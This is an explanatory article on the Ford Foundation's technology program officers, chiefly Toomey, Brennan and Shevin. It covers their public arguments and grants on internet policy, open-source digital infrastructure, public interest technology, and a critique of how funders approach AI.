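# The Ford Foundation's Technology Program Officers and Their Public Writing

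## Internet policy and open-source software: the program's first arguments, from 2008

The Ford Foundation is a private foundation in New York that funds organizations working on social justice, including civil rights groups, arts bodies and anti-poverty campaigns. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936 with $25,000. In Reproducible Builds' *Supporter spotlight* (2021), Michael Brennan, one of the foundation's program officers, put its endowment at $14 billion and its giving at about $500 million a year. Ford now puts the endowment at $16 billion. Since 2008 a small group of its staff has funded work on internet policy, open-source software and, later, artificial intelligence. Several of them, chiefly Brennan, Jenny Toomey, Michelle Shevin and Lori McGlinchey, have also argued publicly for what they fund.

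A program officer drafts a funding strategy, chooses grantees and oversees their grants. Brennan told Reproducible Builds that part of the job was to find areas in technical systems that overlap with Ford's goals and where grants could have a real effect. The officer does not run the funded projects, set the foundation's mission or choose the fields it works in. A board of 16 trustees led the foundation when Brennan gave that interview, and large changes of direction come from above the officers. At the start of 2016, for example, Ford cut its 35 initiatives to 15 and sorted them into seven areas, according to The Borgen Project's *The Ford Foundation Fights Against Inequality*. One of the seven was Internet Freedom. Within an area, the officer has much freedom to decide which problem is urgent and who should work on it.

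The technology team has had several names. It began as a media policy program, and Createquity's *Ford Foundation hires Toomey* (2007) gives Toomey's first post as program officer for Media and Cultural Policy. She later managed a US program named Media Rights and Access, and the Internet Freedom unit grew out of that work, according to RSA Conference's *Jenny Toomey*. The label "Internet Rights" overlapped with these names for some years. The team then became Technology and Society, the name it kept. Its remit widened with each change, first from media policy to the open architecture of the internet. By February 2021, the Ford Foundation (2021) listed three aims that went well past internet policy: to have technologists work in government, charities, universities and companies; to have civil rights advocates and technologists work together; and to make digital infrastructure fairer, meaning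 the shared open-source code, standards and protocols on which other software and the internet depend.

### Jenny Toomey and "Bring in the nerds"

Toomey worked in music before joining Ford. In the 1990s she co-founded Simple Machines, an independent record label with more than 70 releases, and played in the band Tsunami, whose first album sold 20,000 copies. She also wrote a 24-page guide to putting out records and mailed it to anyone who paid the postage, sending about 10,000 copies by her estimate in eWeek's *Jenny Toomey*. Organizing musicians to support a federal plan for low-power radio stations led her to start an online forum on music and technology. In 2000 she founded the Future of Music Coalition, which advocated for musicians in disputes over digital distribution. According to New America's *Jenny Toomey*, she testified before Congress, the Federal Communications Commission and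 the US Copyright Office as the coalition's director.

Jenny Toomey started at Ford in 2008, succeeding Becky Lentz. *Jenny Toomey Takes Over At Ford to Replace Becky Lentz*, a Wetmachine post by someone who had worked with her for six or seven years, welcomed her appointment because she understood both grassroots organizing and Washington. She rose to senior program officer for Internet Rights, served as interim director of the Civic Engagement and Governance program, and then led the Internet Freedom team and its successor. Her latest confirmed post at Ford is director of the Catalyst Fund, a $50 million, three-year investment in public interest technology.

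The clearest early statement of Toomey's case is *Getting Internet policy right*, a 2015 Washington Post op-ed she wrote with Dave Steer, then director of advocacy at the Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser. *Getting Internet policy right* opens with campaigners' recent victories on net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) and surveillance reform. Steer and Toomey argued that the issues were so complex that nobody could keep these gains without public servants who understood both technology and policy. They compared this need to the environmental movement's reliance on ecologists.

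Such people were scarce in government. In *How do we get Internet policy right?*, the same piece under its Post headline, Steer and Toomey cited a report that only 4 percent of computer science graduates went to work for the federal government, while about 70 percent went to the private sector. They wrote that the market would not correct this by itself, and proposed changing the incentives by creating real career paths, so that graduates would look at a state legislature, Congress or a nonprofit the way they looked at Silicon Valley. The headline came from the 2011 debate on the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill, when a member of Congress said it was time to "bring in the nerds".

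The 4 percent figure supports less than the op-ed claims. It measures where graduates go, not how many the government needs or whether laws come out worse without them. The op-ed's only evidence that laws come out worse is one fair anecdote, the piracy debate.

The two foundations then funded something different from the remedy the op-ed had proposed. Ford gave Mozilla $3,390,000 in 2015 to create the Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows program, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good*. The program sent technologists to civil society groups such as the New America Foundation and Public Knowledge, as TechCongress' *Bring in the Nerds* reported when the first cohort started. These groups try to influence policy from outside government. TechCongress, which places technologists with members of Congress, was closer to what the op-ed had asked for, and by 2021 Brennan was naming it among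 the programs Ford supported.

### Michael Brennan and the case for digital infrastructure

Brennan had already followed the career path that Steer and Toomey wanted to create. He earned a PhD in computer science at Drexel University, where he co-founded a privacy and security research lab. During those years he also worked as a technologist in the privacy division of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He then worked at SecondMuse, an innovation consultancy, before joining Ford in 2015. His latest confirmed post, listed in Ford Foundation's *Michael Brennan*, is senior program officer for Technology and Society, with a portfolio of grantees who work on the open internet "through a technical lens".

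That perspective changed what the program funded. Brennan told Reproducible Builds that foundations had long worked on policy and economics but had given much less attention to technical systems that could affect people's lives just as much. His main example was open-source software, which is code that its authors publish for anyone to use, copy and build on without charge.

The program had learned of this subject from Nadia Eghbal, who had left a venture capital job to find out why valuable software tools had no institutional support. Ethan Zuckerman of the MIT Center for Civic Media introduced her to Toomey, who suggested that she turn her findings into a report. Ford sponsored the report, *Roads and Bridges* (Eghbal 2016), and Brennan and his Ford colleague Lori McGlinchey gave guidance during the editing. Ford's own page and the copyright notice both date the report to 2016, and it cites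 figures from April of that year. The Digital Infrastructure Fund wrongly dates it to 2015, and an essay signed by Shevin and Brennan wrongly says it followed from a funders' meeting in 2017.

Her argument, with the additions Ford made in Ford Foundation's *Every day we rely on digital infrastructure built by volunteers*, goes like this:

1. Developers do not write an application from nothing. They assemble it largely from open-source parts, because sharing is cheaper and faster than building.
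2. These parts need upkeep, as bridges do. Somebody has to fix flaws, answer users and keep up with changes in other software.
3. Nobody owns the parts in the usual sense, so maintaining them is nobody's job.
4. Every user, including the richest company, can leave the cost to somebody else. Economists call this the free-rider problem.
5. A few volunteers therefore carry the work, often one person per project, until they burn out or miss something.

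Eghbal's main example is OpenSSL, a free set of encryption tools that websites use to protect passwords and card numbers in transit. Developers started it in 1998, and by her account two-thirds of all web servers used it by 2014. One person, Stephen Henson, worked on it full time. Steve Marquess, a consultant to the US Defense Department who helped the project, was shocked to learn that Henson earned a fifth as much as he did. Marquess set up a foundation to raise money, but donations never passed $2,000 a year. Revenue from contracts stayed under $1 million, and much of that went to security testing and servers.

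In April 2014 Neel Mehta, an engineer at Google, found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, and an engineer at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the same one two days later. The flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, had entered the code in a 2011 update. It let an attacker capture passwords, card numbers and other private data from a vulnerable server, and it affected Instagram, Gmail and Netflix. Marquess wrote that it was unsurprising that a few overworked volunteers had missed it, and that he wondered why such things did not happen more often.

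The donations that followed support the free-rider step better than the flaw itself does. About 200 people sent the first donations, totaling $9,000. Companies then gave larger sums, including $160,000 from Smartisan, a Chinese phone maker, which was the largest. OpenSSL ended up with enough to pay four people for three years. The companies clearly could pay but hadn't until the damage made headlines. It is harder to say whether more staff would have caught the bug, since well-funded software has serious flaws too, but one full-time developer is little protection for that much of the web.

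Because Ford's mission is to fight inequality rather than fix software, it also had to connect the two. In *Announcing $1.3M in funding for digital infrastructure research*, the foundation argued that when digital infrastructure fails, people with money and connections will find another way, while those on the margins will bear the higher costs and lose access. This is the weakest part of Ford's case. Heartbleed exposed rich and poor users alike. Ford's other example was a 2013 flaw that took the code-sharing site RubyGems offline for days because its maintainers all had day jobs, and by Ford's own account it did little harm. Eghbal makes a better argument about inequality by looking at who gets to write the code. Unpaid work favors people who can afford to do it. She cites an analysis in which women made up 5.4 percent of open-source contributors, against roughly 15 to 20 percent of technical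 staff at software companies. Since employers often look at open-source work when they hire, the exclusion carries over into paid jobs.

Little of this reasoning appears under Brennan's name alone. Inside Philanthropy credits him with a passage from the $1.3 million announcement that describes the internet as "a new public good". The rest of his public record on the subject is mainly the joint essay with Shevin, the Reproducible Builds interview and statements in press releases. Ford mostly left long argued pieces to Eghbal.

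### What Ford paid for

In 2018 Ford and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports scientific research, created the Digital Infrastructure Fund. A six-week call in June drew more than 240 applications. An advisory panel helped the foundations choose 13, which received a total of $1.3 million, or about $100,000 each. Ford managed eight of the grants and Sloan managed five.

The money went to researchers. A group at the University of Washington worked on how to measure "underproduction", and one at New York University looked for legal tools to counter under-maintenance. Caroline Sinders, an independent researcher, studied how to reduce harassment in open-source communities. Shevin and Brennan reported early results in 2019, when 34 researchers were at work. One team had found that burnout was common whether or not a developer's contributions were visible. Several had trouble deciding what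 counts as "critical digital infrastructure", which makes it harder for a funder to choose which maintainers to pay.

Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network and Mozilla joined Ford and Sloan for a second round in 2020. Mozilla contributed $25,000, and Ford Foundation again counted 13 research grants. In *$1.3M in grants go towards making the web’s open source infrastructure*, Coldewey reported $1.3 million split among 13 projects, the same figures as in the first round. He was most likely describing the second round, because his opening example, software that city governments use and create, matches none of the first round's questions. In Ford Foundation's *Major Philanthropies Tackle Inequality by Strengthening How Open Source Code is Developed*, Brennan tied the new projects to climate change and recovery from covid-19, and welcomed the growing list of grantmakers.

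Ford also supported groups that do the work or help those who do. Reproducible Builds develops ways to verify that the program a user downloads comes from the published source code. Outreachy pays interns from under-represented groups to work on open-source projects, and the Internet Security Research Group gives websites a free way to offer secure connections. Such support can be fragile. Code for Science & Society, a US nonprofit, ran an incubator for digital infrastructure projects and took in a second cohort in 2023 with money from Ford and Omidyar. The next year it closed its original grant-supported programs department.

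In a separate line of grants, the Ford Foundation paid for civil society groups to take part in standards bodies, where engineers agree on the rules that let different machines and networks work together. These rules can determine, for instance, how much of a person's activity a network operator can see. Governments and companies used to set them largely among themselves. The groups Ford funded were Article 19, a free-expression organization; the American Civil Liberties Union; the Center for Democracy and Technology; and the Web Accessibility Initiative, which works to make the web usable for people with disabilities. According to Ford, Article 19 now represents the public interest at every major standards body, but Ford names no standard that came out differently as a result of the groups' participation.

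### Should companies pay instead?

Open-source developers themselves questioned why a charity should pay to maintain code that companies make fortunes from. After Heartbleed, Marquess addressed the Fortune 1000, writing that these firms built OpenSSL into products they sold, asked its volunteers for free advice, and had "never lifted a finger" in return.

Ford's closest thing to a reply is the report it sponsored. Eghbal agreed that companies are well placed to pay and wanted more of them to do so, but she had doubts about relying on them. Between 2011 and 2013, the hosting company Engine Yard employed the main author of rvm, a widely used tool for the Ruby programming language, along with maintainers of several other Ruby projects. When it cut back for ordinary business reasons, all of these projects lost their full-time maintainers at almost the same time. Sponsors can also gain too much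 control. StrongLoop took over Express.js, a popular web application framework, kept the administrative rights to itself and gave less help than the developers around the project had expected. Maintainers employed by a company also tend to prioritize the fixes it needs.

These are good reasons to have some independent money, but they do not show that philanthropy can replace the companies. By the Linux Foundation's count, paid developers already did more than 80 percent of the work on the Linux kernel. After Heartbleed, the foundation raised nearly $4 million from 13 companies for security projects, more than Ford and Sloan's two research rounds together. Software Heritage's *The invisible code running the world (and who pays for it)* (2026) reports that Dario Taraborelli of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, speaking at a symposium, put the funding gap at $10 billion a year. Against that figure,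 grants of $100,000 make sense as a way to gather evidence and persuade others. Brennan seems to have seen them this way, since he called Reproducible Builds a model Ford could "point to" in its advocacy.

A more recent critique, *Taking Roads and Bridges literally* (2026), uses Eghbal's metaphor to argue against both answers. It begins with how the United States maintains its bridges. Since 1971, after a collapse that killed 46 people, federal rules have required certified inspectors to examine every public-road bridge longer than twenty feet, normally every 24 months, whoever owns it. Fuel tax provides steady funding. The essay compares corporate sponsorship and foundation grants to the Adopt-a-Highway scheme, in which a local business pays for litter collection and gets its name on a sign. The scheme does some good, but no state relies on it for the structural upkeep of bridges. The essay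 recommends maintenance contracts with a public buyer and cites Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays maintainers for defined services.

Eghbal had warned against central control because nobody can predict which projects will matter. The 2026 proposal partly addresses this concern, since the state would pay for maintenance and a dated report on a project's condition, and leave new features to the developers. The proposal also explains why the 2016 report went no further. That report was written for companies and foundations, which don't maintain bridges or other public infrastructure. If the criticism is right, Ford's lasting contribution was to give governments a way of talking about the problem, and governments have to supply the mechanism for solving it.

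### The tech fellows

Brennan also helped develop and manage Ford's tech fellow program, which applied the argument about missing expertise to the foundation itself. Tech fellows are people with technology expertise who spend two years inside one of the foundation's programs, advising its staff and grantees. In 2016, the foundation published a first-person essay launching the program, and the career it describes matches Brennan's. The writer recalls getting "confused looks and blank stares" after telling fellow computer scientists about wanting to use technology for social change.

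The first three openings, which Clift (2016) circulated to civic technology mailing lists, were in Equitable Development, Civic Engagement and Government, and Gender, Racial and Ethnic Justice, rather than in the technology team. Ford wanted people who could, for example, explain to a criminal justice program officer what an algorithm was doing in a courtroom. Brennan (2017), in *Ford Foundation Hiring Technology Fellows*, recruited the next cohort for the same purpose, seeking people who would shape how technology informed other programs' work.

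The fellows, whose backgrounds were more varied than their title suggests, described the job in *Technology and social justice*, a series of interviews that Ford published. One had come from organizing and human rights work and had no technology degree. This fellow worried that nobody knew enough about who might go uncounted in the 2020 US census, the first to run mostly online, or how safe the data would be. Another, on the Youth Opportunity and Learning team, pointed out that people who use a search engine also supply the data that improves it, and wanted young people to understand the exchange. The interviewee in Ford Foundation's *A technologist approaches technology with a healthy dose of skepticism* was a former social worker in juvenile detention. This fellow said that courts were using software to predict which defendants were a risk before trial, and that it might reduce racial and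 gender bias, but that nobody had fully tested whether it did.

Ford hired the consultancy Reboot to follow the first cohorts of tech fellows. Reboot's findings appear in the Ford Foundation's *Lessons from the foundation's tech fellows program*, which Brennan introduced with a colleague. Reboot reported that the fellows had changed how staff across the foundation talked about technology. One fellow had worked with program officers from several teams on a common approach to digital security. Reboot also found that the fellows' title was ambiguous "at best", that fellows needed clear job descriptions at the start, and that their knowledge could leave with them after two years. It gave no measure of whether grants had improved, and it was partly judging its own advice because it had helped Ford adjust the program as it ran.

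The program continued after those first cohorts. In 2026 Ford advertised one fellowship in digital safety and security for high-risk grantees and another in AI and philanthropy. The AI fellowship, described in Ford Foundation's *Technology Fellow*, has a salary of $166,000 to $170,000. The AI fellow trains Ford's staff to use AI tools and to judge when not to use them.

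## The case for public interest technology, 2019 to 2024

Michelle Shevin was one of Ford's tech fellows and later managed the Catalyst Fund under Toomey. The fellows advised a single foundation, but from 2019 Toomey and Shevin argued that governments, charities, universities and companies all needed people like them, and that philanthropy should pay to create a field that would supply them.

The Ford Foundation uses the term "public interest technology" for the work that people with technical skill do for the public's benefit. It counts engineers, designers, legal experts, artists, activists and members of affected communities as technologists. Part of their work is to ask whether certain technologies should exist at all.

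The argument starts from the claim that technology is now used to decide matters of rights and welfare, such as who waits for trial in jail or who receives a benefit. The institutions that should keep it in check have too few people who understand it. Ford had helped build a field before. In the 1960s and 1970s, it funded the growth of public interest law, in which lawyers represent people and causes that could not otherwise afford them. Toomey and Shevin concluded that the same method could work again.

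### Rules written into software

Toomey made the argument at most length in *Building the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure of the Future*, a 2022 essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review that she wrote with Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor of government and technology. They begin with the Model T, which went on sale in 1908. Cars ran off the road and killed pedestrians, and nobody had agreed who owned the roads. By their account, car executives, legislators, civil society groups and consumers then realized that inaction was dangerous, and over a century they produced speed limits, stop signs, seat belts, insurance and emissions checks. Toomey and Sweeney compare today's new apps, currencies and algorithms to hundreds of Model Ts arriving every year.

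This history leaves out most of the conflict. Federal rules did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Model T. The history is also mainly one of binding rules. Experts had to work out what the rules should be, but the example supports the case for regulation more directly than the case for a new profession.

Their argument is stronger when it concerns software that already governs people. In an October 2022 email interview for Government Technology's *What Can Gov Tech Gain from Philanthropic Funding?*, Toomey quoted Sweeney's remark that technology design is the new policymaker. Her example was student loan forgiveness, a policy for millions of people that relied on an online application meant to take minutes. People who can't get through the form don't benefit from the policy, even if they are legally entitled to it.

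Most of the cases in these essays involve algorithmic harm, meaning injury or unfair treatment caused by automated decisions. Toomey and Sweeney describe how advertisers on Facebook used data that stood in for race, age and gender to keep some groups from seeing job and housing ads. *More Technology Experts Are Needed for Government and Nonprofit Jobs*, which Toomey wrote for The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2022, adds the facial recognition that the US tax agency tried and scrapped, and Pattern, a Justice Department tool for deciding which federal prisoners qualify for early release. She called both racially biased or biased, without giving figures. Only the case about scoring criminal defendants includes a figure.

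### Where the 77 percent came from

Toomey and Sweeney write that more than 20 states use algorithms to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. They explain that these algorithms learn from records of police stops and arrests. Black people are more than twice as likely as white people to be arrested, and more than five times as likely to be stopped without just cause, so the algorithms will rate them as riskier. They add that some of the algorithms were 77 percent more likely to "erroneously predict" a violent offense by a Black defendant than by a white one.

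The essay does not name a study, but its figure matches ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, got two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives each defendant scores from 1 to 10, and the county used it when deciding whom to release before trial. Reporters matched the scores to criminal records to see who committed a new offense within two years.

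They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome, in this case a medium or high score for violence instead of a low one. They controlled for age, sex, earlier offenses, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person in fact reoffended. Being Black had a coefficient of 0.659, which multiplies the odds by about 1.93. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offenses and does not reoffend, the estimated chance of a higher score is about 9.6 percent. For an otherwise identical Black man, it is about 17 percent, which is 77 percent higher.

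The number therefore measures who got higher scores, whether or not the scores turned out to be right. The model applies the same multiplier to people who went on to commit a violent crime, for whom a higher score was correct. Toomey and Sweeney misreported this number, their essay's main statistic, as a rate of mistakes. ProPublica measured mistakes separately and found a larger gap. The tool wrongly marked Black defendants as a higher risk for violence twice as often as it did white defendants, so the essay understates the problem it describes. The essay also refers to "some of these algorithms", but the study covers one tool in one county.

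ProPublica reported in its original story that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. The company has a point, since a higher score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with a higher score for crime in general, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Yet among those who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a higher score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Both results can hold because about 51 percent of the Black defendants in this sample reoffended and about 39 percent of the white defendants did. With rates that far apart, a score that is equally reliable for both groups will tend to give higher scores to a larger share of the people who do not reoffend in the group with the higher rate. Toomey and Sweeney do not discuss which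 kind of equality a court should want, which is a question of values.

Their point about policing is still relevant, though, because ProPublica counted a person as reoffending when a new offense led to a jail booking. If police are quicker to arrest Black people, that bias affects both the score and the records used to check it. On the other hand, the regression groups age, a very strong predictor, into only three bands, so age differences within a band could look like an effect of race. The case supports the claims that software now affects people's liberty and that checking it takes statistical skill, but it is much weaker as a simple example of a biased machine.

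### Too few technical staff

In 2022, Toomey gave two conflicting figures for the shortage. Toomey and Sweeney wrote in their essay that 27 percent of federal IT job announcements in 2021 never led to a hire, leaving 1,443 jobs unfilled. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Toomey wrote that 31 percent of "all federal IT jobs" went unfilled that year. The first figure measures failed recruiting, while the wording of the second suggests that nearly a third of the government's technology posts stood empty. Neither essay gives the rate for other federal jobs, so readers can't tell whether the rate for technology jobs was unusual.

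The Chronicle essay's comparison of two websites is a better argument. Early in 2022 the federal government offered free Covid-19 test kits online. Eighteen people from the Postal Service and the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the government, built the site in three weeks. It handled 68 million visitors in its first week, and most people got their kits within weeks. Toomey contrasted this with healthcare.gov, the health insurance site whose launch went badly in 2013. She attributed the difference to public interest technologists taking part from the start.

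That is probably part of the explanation. But the test site mostly had to record an address, while healthcare.gov had to work out what each person was eligible for and sell them insurance. The jobs differed so much in difficulty that the contrast can't show how much the staff mattered. The government had also created the Digital Service in response to the healthcare.gov failure, without waiting for a new academic field.

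Toomey blamed agencies' lack of technical expertise on leaders who don't see the need for technical staff, a lack of training that combines technology with law or policy, and a habit of hiring outside consultants instead of building expertise in-house. Universities can fix the training, but more graduates will not help much if agencies keep hiring consultants. Whether they do depends on budgets and rules that foundations don't control. Toomey and Sweeney noted that Congress put less than $2 billion into technology and cybersecurity in the 2021 American Rescue Plan, down from a proposed $10 billion.

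Shevin was warier of success stories about technology. In the Ford Foundation's *A Sci-Fi Fan's Journey Into Public Interest Tech*, written while she was still a tech fellow, she attacked "technosolutionism", the belief that starting with technology can solve social problems of all kinds. She argued that complex problems have several causes, and that people who treat these problems as solvable tend to leave the causes alone, so the problems return in new and sometimes worse forms. Her example was structural racism, which continued in the criminal justice system after the abolition of slavery.

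In Broward County, this would mean that a fairer score is not enough, because the arrests behind it would continue as before. The warning is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with Toomey's test-kit website, which did solve its problem. Shevin's essay doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds of problem apart. She advises newcomers to find an organization they can help change and to read science fiction if they don't already.

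### How far the comparison with law holds

Toomey relied on law more than on any other precedent. She wrote in the Chronicle that Ford and other funders had driven much of the growth of public interest law by paying for legal education and research, legal-justice groups and pro bono work. She argued that technology should follow a "similar trajectory", starting with young people who want careers in government. Shevin's FWD50 speaker biography, *Michelle Shevin*, also takes public interest law as a model and calls for public-centered institutions and networks of allied organizations.

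Some of the methods of public interest law transfer easily to technology. Universities can run technology clinics much as law schools run legal ones. U.S. Digital Response lends volunteer technologists to governments in a crisis, which is similar to pro bono legal work.

But the United States already had an established legal profession by the 1960s, with law schools and bar exams, and Ford paid for part of it to serve different people. States also license lawyers and can revoke their licenses. Public interest technology has nothing like this, which Shevin saw as an advantage. She wrote that the field has "no list of qualifications", no standard job title and no obvious degree, so almost any background will do. Hers included anthropology and evolutionary biology. This openness lets in people whom a computer science department would miss, but it also means that employers have no ready way to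 judge who is competent and that nobody can bar a practitioner who does harm.

Lawyers also have clients, to whom they owe loyalty and who can complain or sue if they fail. A technologist who serves "the public" answers in practice to an employer or a funder. The Hill's *Public interest technology must be for everyone* made a related complaint, asking why anyone trusts technologists who "build demos and disappear" when nobody would trust a lawyer who argued a case for a single day.

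The biggest difference is that lawyers can go to court. A judge has to rule on a properly brought case and can order the losing side to change what it does, whereas no one has to act on a technologist's finding. The successes that Toomey and Sweeney list all depended on someone else's decision. They credit the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table, a coalition of more than 30 organizations that began with Ford money in 2011, with persuading the Federal Communications Commission to limit the cost of calls from prison. The coalition also got Google to ban ads for payday loans. Airbnb rebuilt its booking process after evidence that hosts of Asian origin earned up to 20 percent less than white hosts in some places. The commission could impose its limit, but Google and Airbnb acted voluntarily and could reverse their decisions.

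Law is therefore a good precedent for how to spend the money but a poor guide to the likely results. Technologists seem most useful when they work with lawyers and regulators who already have the power to compel others to act.

### What the Catalyst Fund paid for

*Catalyst Fund*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, dates the $50 million fund's launch to 2019 and its spending to 2020 through 2022. Ford approved the budget in 2020, according to the foundation's *Why Impact Investing Needs to Prioritize Public Interest Technology*. At about $17 million a year, the fund was roughly 3 percent of Ford's $500 million in annual giving. Ford says it has committed over $100 million to public interest technology since 2016.

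Toomey told Government Technology that not every kind of capital suits infrastructure in the public interest. The fund accordingly paid for institutions that no investor would expect to profit from:

- The Public Interest Technology University Network, which New America hosts, helps universities develop courses, research and practical projects. At its first annual meeting, in October 2019, it announced more than $3.1 million in grants. It had 43 members in 2021, and 49 members and eight international affiliates by the time of Toomey and Sweeney's essay.
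- The Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund pools money from several foundations. Siegel Family Endowment's *Allied Work* names Ford, Schmidt Futures, Pivotal Ventures and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation among its past and present members. Ford kept paying after the Catalyst Fund's three years were over: Ford Foundation's *New Venture Fund* records a grant of $2,103,000 in April 2024, and a second Ford grant record adds $1.5 million that October.
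- A National Science Foundation program on the responsible design, development and deployment of technologies brought in the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *Michelle Shevin* describes her as a founding partner of both this program and the pooled fund.

How much other funders added is uncertain. InfluenceWatch reports Toomey as saying that the fund's announcement helped mobilize more than $150 million from partner foundations. The Ford page it cites gives more than $130 million, and InfluenceWatch uses that figure further down. The lower figure is safer. It is also unclear from "helped mobilize" how much of this money the partners would have spent anyway. Two of them, Schmidt Futures and Omidyar Network, had technology interests of their own.

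By about 2023 the Ford Foundation was also publishing a case for private investment. The piece argued that venture capitalists were investing billions in AI and that civil society, with its limited funds, could not protect the public alone. It called on impact investors, who want a social benefit as well as a return, to back a new generation of responsible technology companies, but acknowledged that very few such companies had so far produced the returns venture capitalists look for.

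### Measuring a field with a loose name

The closest thing to an evaluation is Lusk (2021), *Public Interest Technology University Network*, which surveyed the network's members and searched their public records for related work. Forty-two of the 43 universities answered the survey. The network paid for the study, and Lusk's team carried it out at Boston University, itself a member.

The team found more than 1,300 related programs, degrees, centers and other resources. Only 28 had "public interest technology" in their names, and Arizona State University offered the only degree with that title. Lusk asked respondents which of 12 fields, from data science for good to accessible design, belonged to public interest technology, and at least 73 percent said yes to each. Respondents largely agreed on some aims, above all teaching technologists to think about ethics. But one called the term more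 a label that universities wanted to support than a coherent concept, and Lusk concluded that the field was "at risk of remaining nebulous".

This makes growth very hard to measure. A supporter can count 1,300 programs and a skeptic 28, and many of the 1,300, such as ordinary data science degrees, would exist without Ford. The survey is more informative about money and jobs. Nearly three-quarters of members named the network as a source of funds for this work, more than any other source, and just under half named federal grants. Half strongly agreed that their university did a good job of encouraging students toward private sector careers, and 38 percent said the same of the public sector. This is discouraging for a program meant to send graduates to governments and charities, though the program was only two years old at the time.

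Three years later, Anne Washington and Joanne Cheung were still asking technologists to clarify what the "public interest" is, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Towards Defining Public Interest Technology* (2024). They also wanted more openness about conflicts of interest, and Ford's own publishing shows why. Ford sponsored the series that included Toomey and Sweeney's essay, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology* marks articles in the series as "sponsored". The essay praises Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab, which planned to take one or two students to present their experiments to regulators in Washington and ended up taking 26. It discloses that Sweeney co-leads the lab but not that Ford had given the lab $3 million, a grant that appears in Lusk's report.

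The sponsorship did not keep out all disagreement. *Co-Powering an Emergent Horizon*, in the same Stanford Social Innovation Review series, argued for talking less about tools that could be called "public interest" and more about communities' power to resist or redirect technology. Nkonde's *A Case for Critical Public Interest Technologists* similarly asked people in the field to be critical of unequal power.

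InfluenceWatch objects from the other political side. It calls Ford left-of-center and disinformation an "undefined concept", and it describes the fund's values as "critical race theory-influenced". It cites Toomey's Government Technology interview for that last description, but she named justice, accountability and equity and said nothing about critical race theory. A milder charge of partisanship is still fair, because Ford's definition of the field includes equity and the perspectives of marginalized groups. Someone who thinks the public interest lies mainly in cheaper services or less crime would have trouble fitting in.

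*Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026), from the Bridgespan Group, includes assessments of the decade by Katy Knight and Joshua Elder, who lead the Siegel Family Endowment. Siegel has funded the field alongside Ford for more than ten years, so both had reason to judge it favorably. Knight said the community had grown too large for any one room and rejected the idea that AI needed a separate field. Elder counted the coalition of universities, researchers and funders among the biggest successes, but said coalition building was not enough and ideas had to become action. Universities had worked together while grants required it, he said, and this "wasn't sustainable". Lusk's survey had found the same dependence in 2021, when the network was two years old and its members already relied on it for money more than on any other source.

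## Michelle Shevin's criticism of technology funders, 2025 and 2026

Shevin left Ford after managing the Catalyst Fund. She and Charley Johnson then wrote two essays arguing that foundations approach technology grants the wrong way. When the first essay appeared, Johnson ran a program at the research institute Data & Society that brought together government leaders, academics and practitioners.

### From Ford to consulting

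Shevin left Ford around the end of 2024, and no later than March 26, 2025, when *How Philanthropy Can Use the “AI Moment” to Build More Just Futures* (Johnson and Shevin, 2025) identified her as Ford's former senior program manager. In a February 2026 interview for the *Alumni Spotlight* of Luminary Labs, an innovation consultancy where she had worked through 2017, she said that she had spent seven years at the foundation and had moved on after "finishing my term". FWD50's speaker page and an undated Ford staff page still list her in her old post.

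In 2025 she founded Future Preservation Society, a consulting firm that helps organizations, foundations and movement leaders with security, fundraising and research. Johnson has since left Data & Society and now coaches and advises leaders in business, government, nonprofits and philanthropy.

Both authors therefore sell the kind of help that their essays urge foundations to seek. But Shevin held similar views before she began selling it. In 2022, while she still worked at Ford, she and two community organizers wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders should share their power more fairly and that communities must lead. Tech Policy Press, which published both later essays, disclosed a 2024 grant from Ford.

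### Starting from the technology

Johnson and Shevin write that since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, funders interested in technology have asked what they should do about AI, and how they can build anything of their own while they are busy limiting the harm that companies do. Johnson and Shevin call both questions reactive, because funders who ask the first take the technology as given, and funders who ask the second let companies set the agenda. By 2025, they add, the US government was doing similar harm by feeding public data into AI systems while gutting the agencies that run public services. They want funders to describe the society they hope for, work back from it to the present, and only then decide whether AI has a place in it.

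In their view, democratic control of AI depends less on computing power than on how people deal with one another. They call for "relational infrastructure", meaning lasting ties and meeting places for people who affect the same problem from different positions. Officials, for example, usually stick to talking points in public, so Johnson's program asked them to speak as individuals rather than for their agencies. They also call for "translational infrastructure", the continuing work of learning how people with other expertise see a problem. They argue that one or two training sessions can't do this, because the participants may not agree on what the problem is.

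Their main example comes from Ramsey County, Minnesota, which planned a model to predict which children would come into contact with the police. The county thought its problem was not knowing which children were at risk. Parents and the Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, a community group, thought the problem was the heavy policing and poverty behind the data, and expected the model to single out the same children again. They brought officials evidence from hundreds of listening sessions. The county dropped the model and created a board through which residents could influence later decisions.

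The essay, published in two parts on the same page, makes these recommendations to funders:

- Pay for places, in person and online, where people can keep meeting, even when this looks inefficient.
- Support long-running exchanges among officials, experts and residents instead of one-off training.
- Admit openly that funders have power over grantees, so that grantees feel able to raise problems.
- Let the people whom a technology harms most shape the work. Before one workshop with a government agency, Johnson's program had community groups set the agenda and define success.
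- Help groups elsewhere copy methods for refusing or rethinking a technology. The authors say funders show little interest in this while they go on paying for "positive use cases for AI".
- Back grantees who are already working out different futures, such as the young people in Encode Justice's chapters, who are writing their own program for technology policy.

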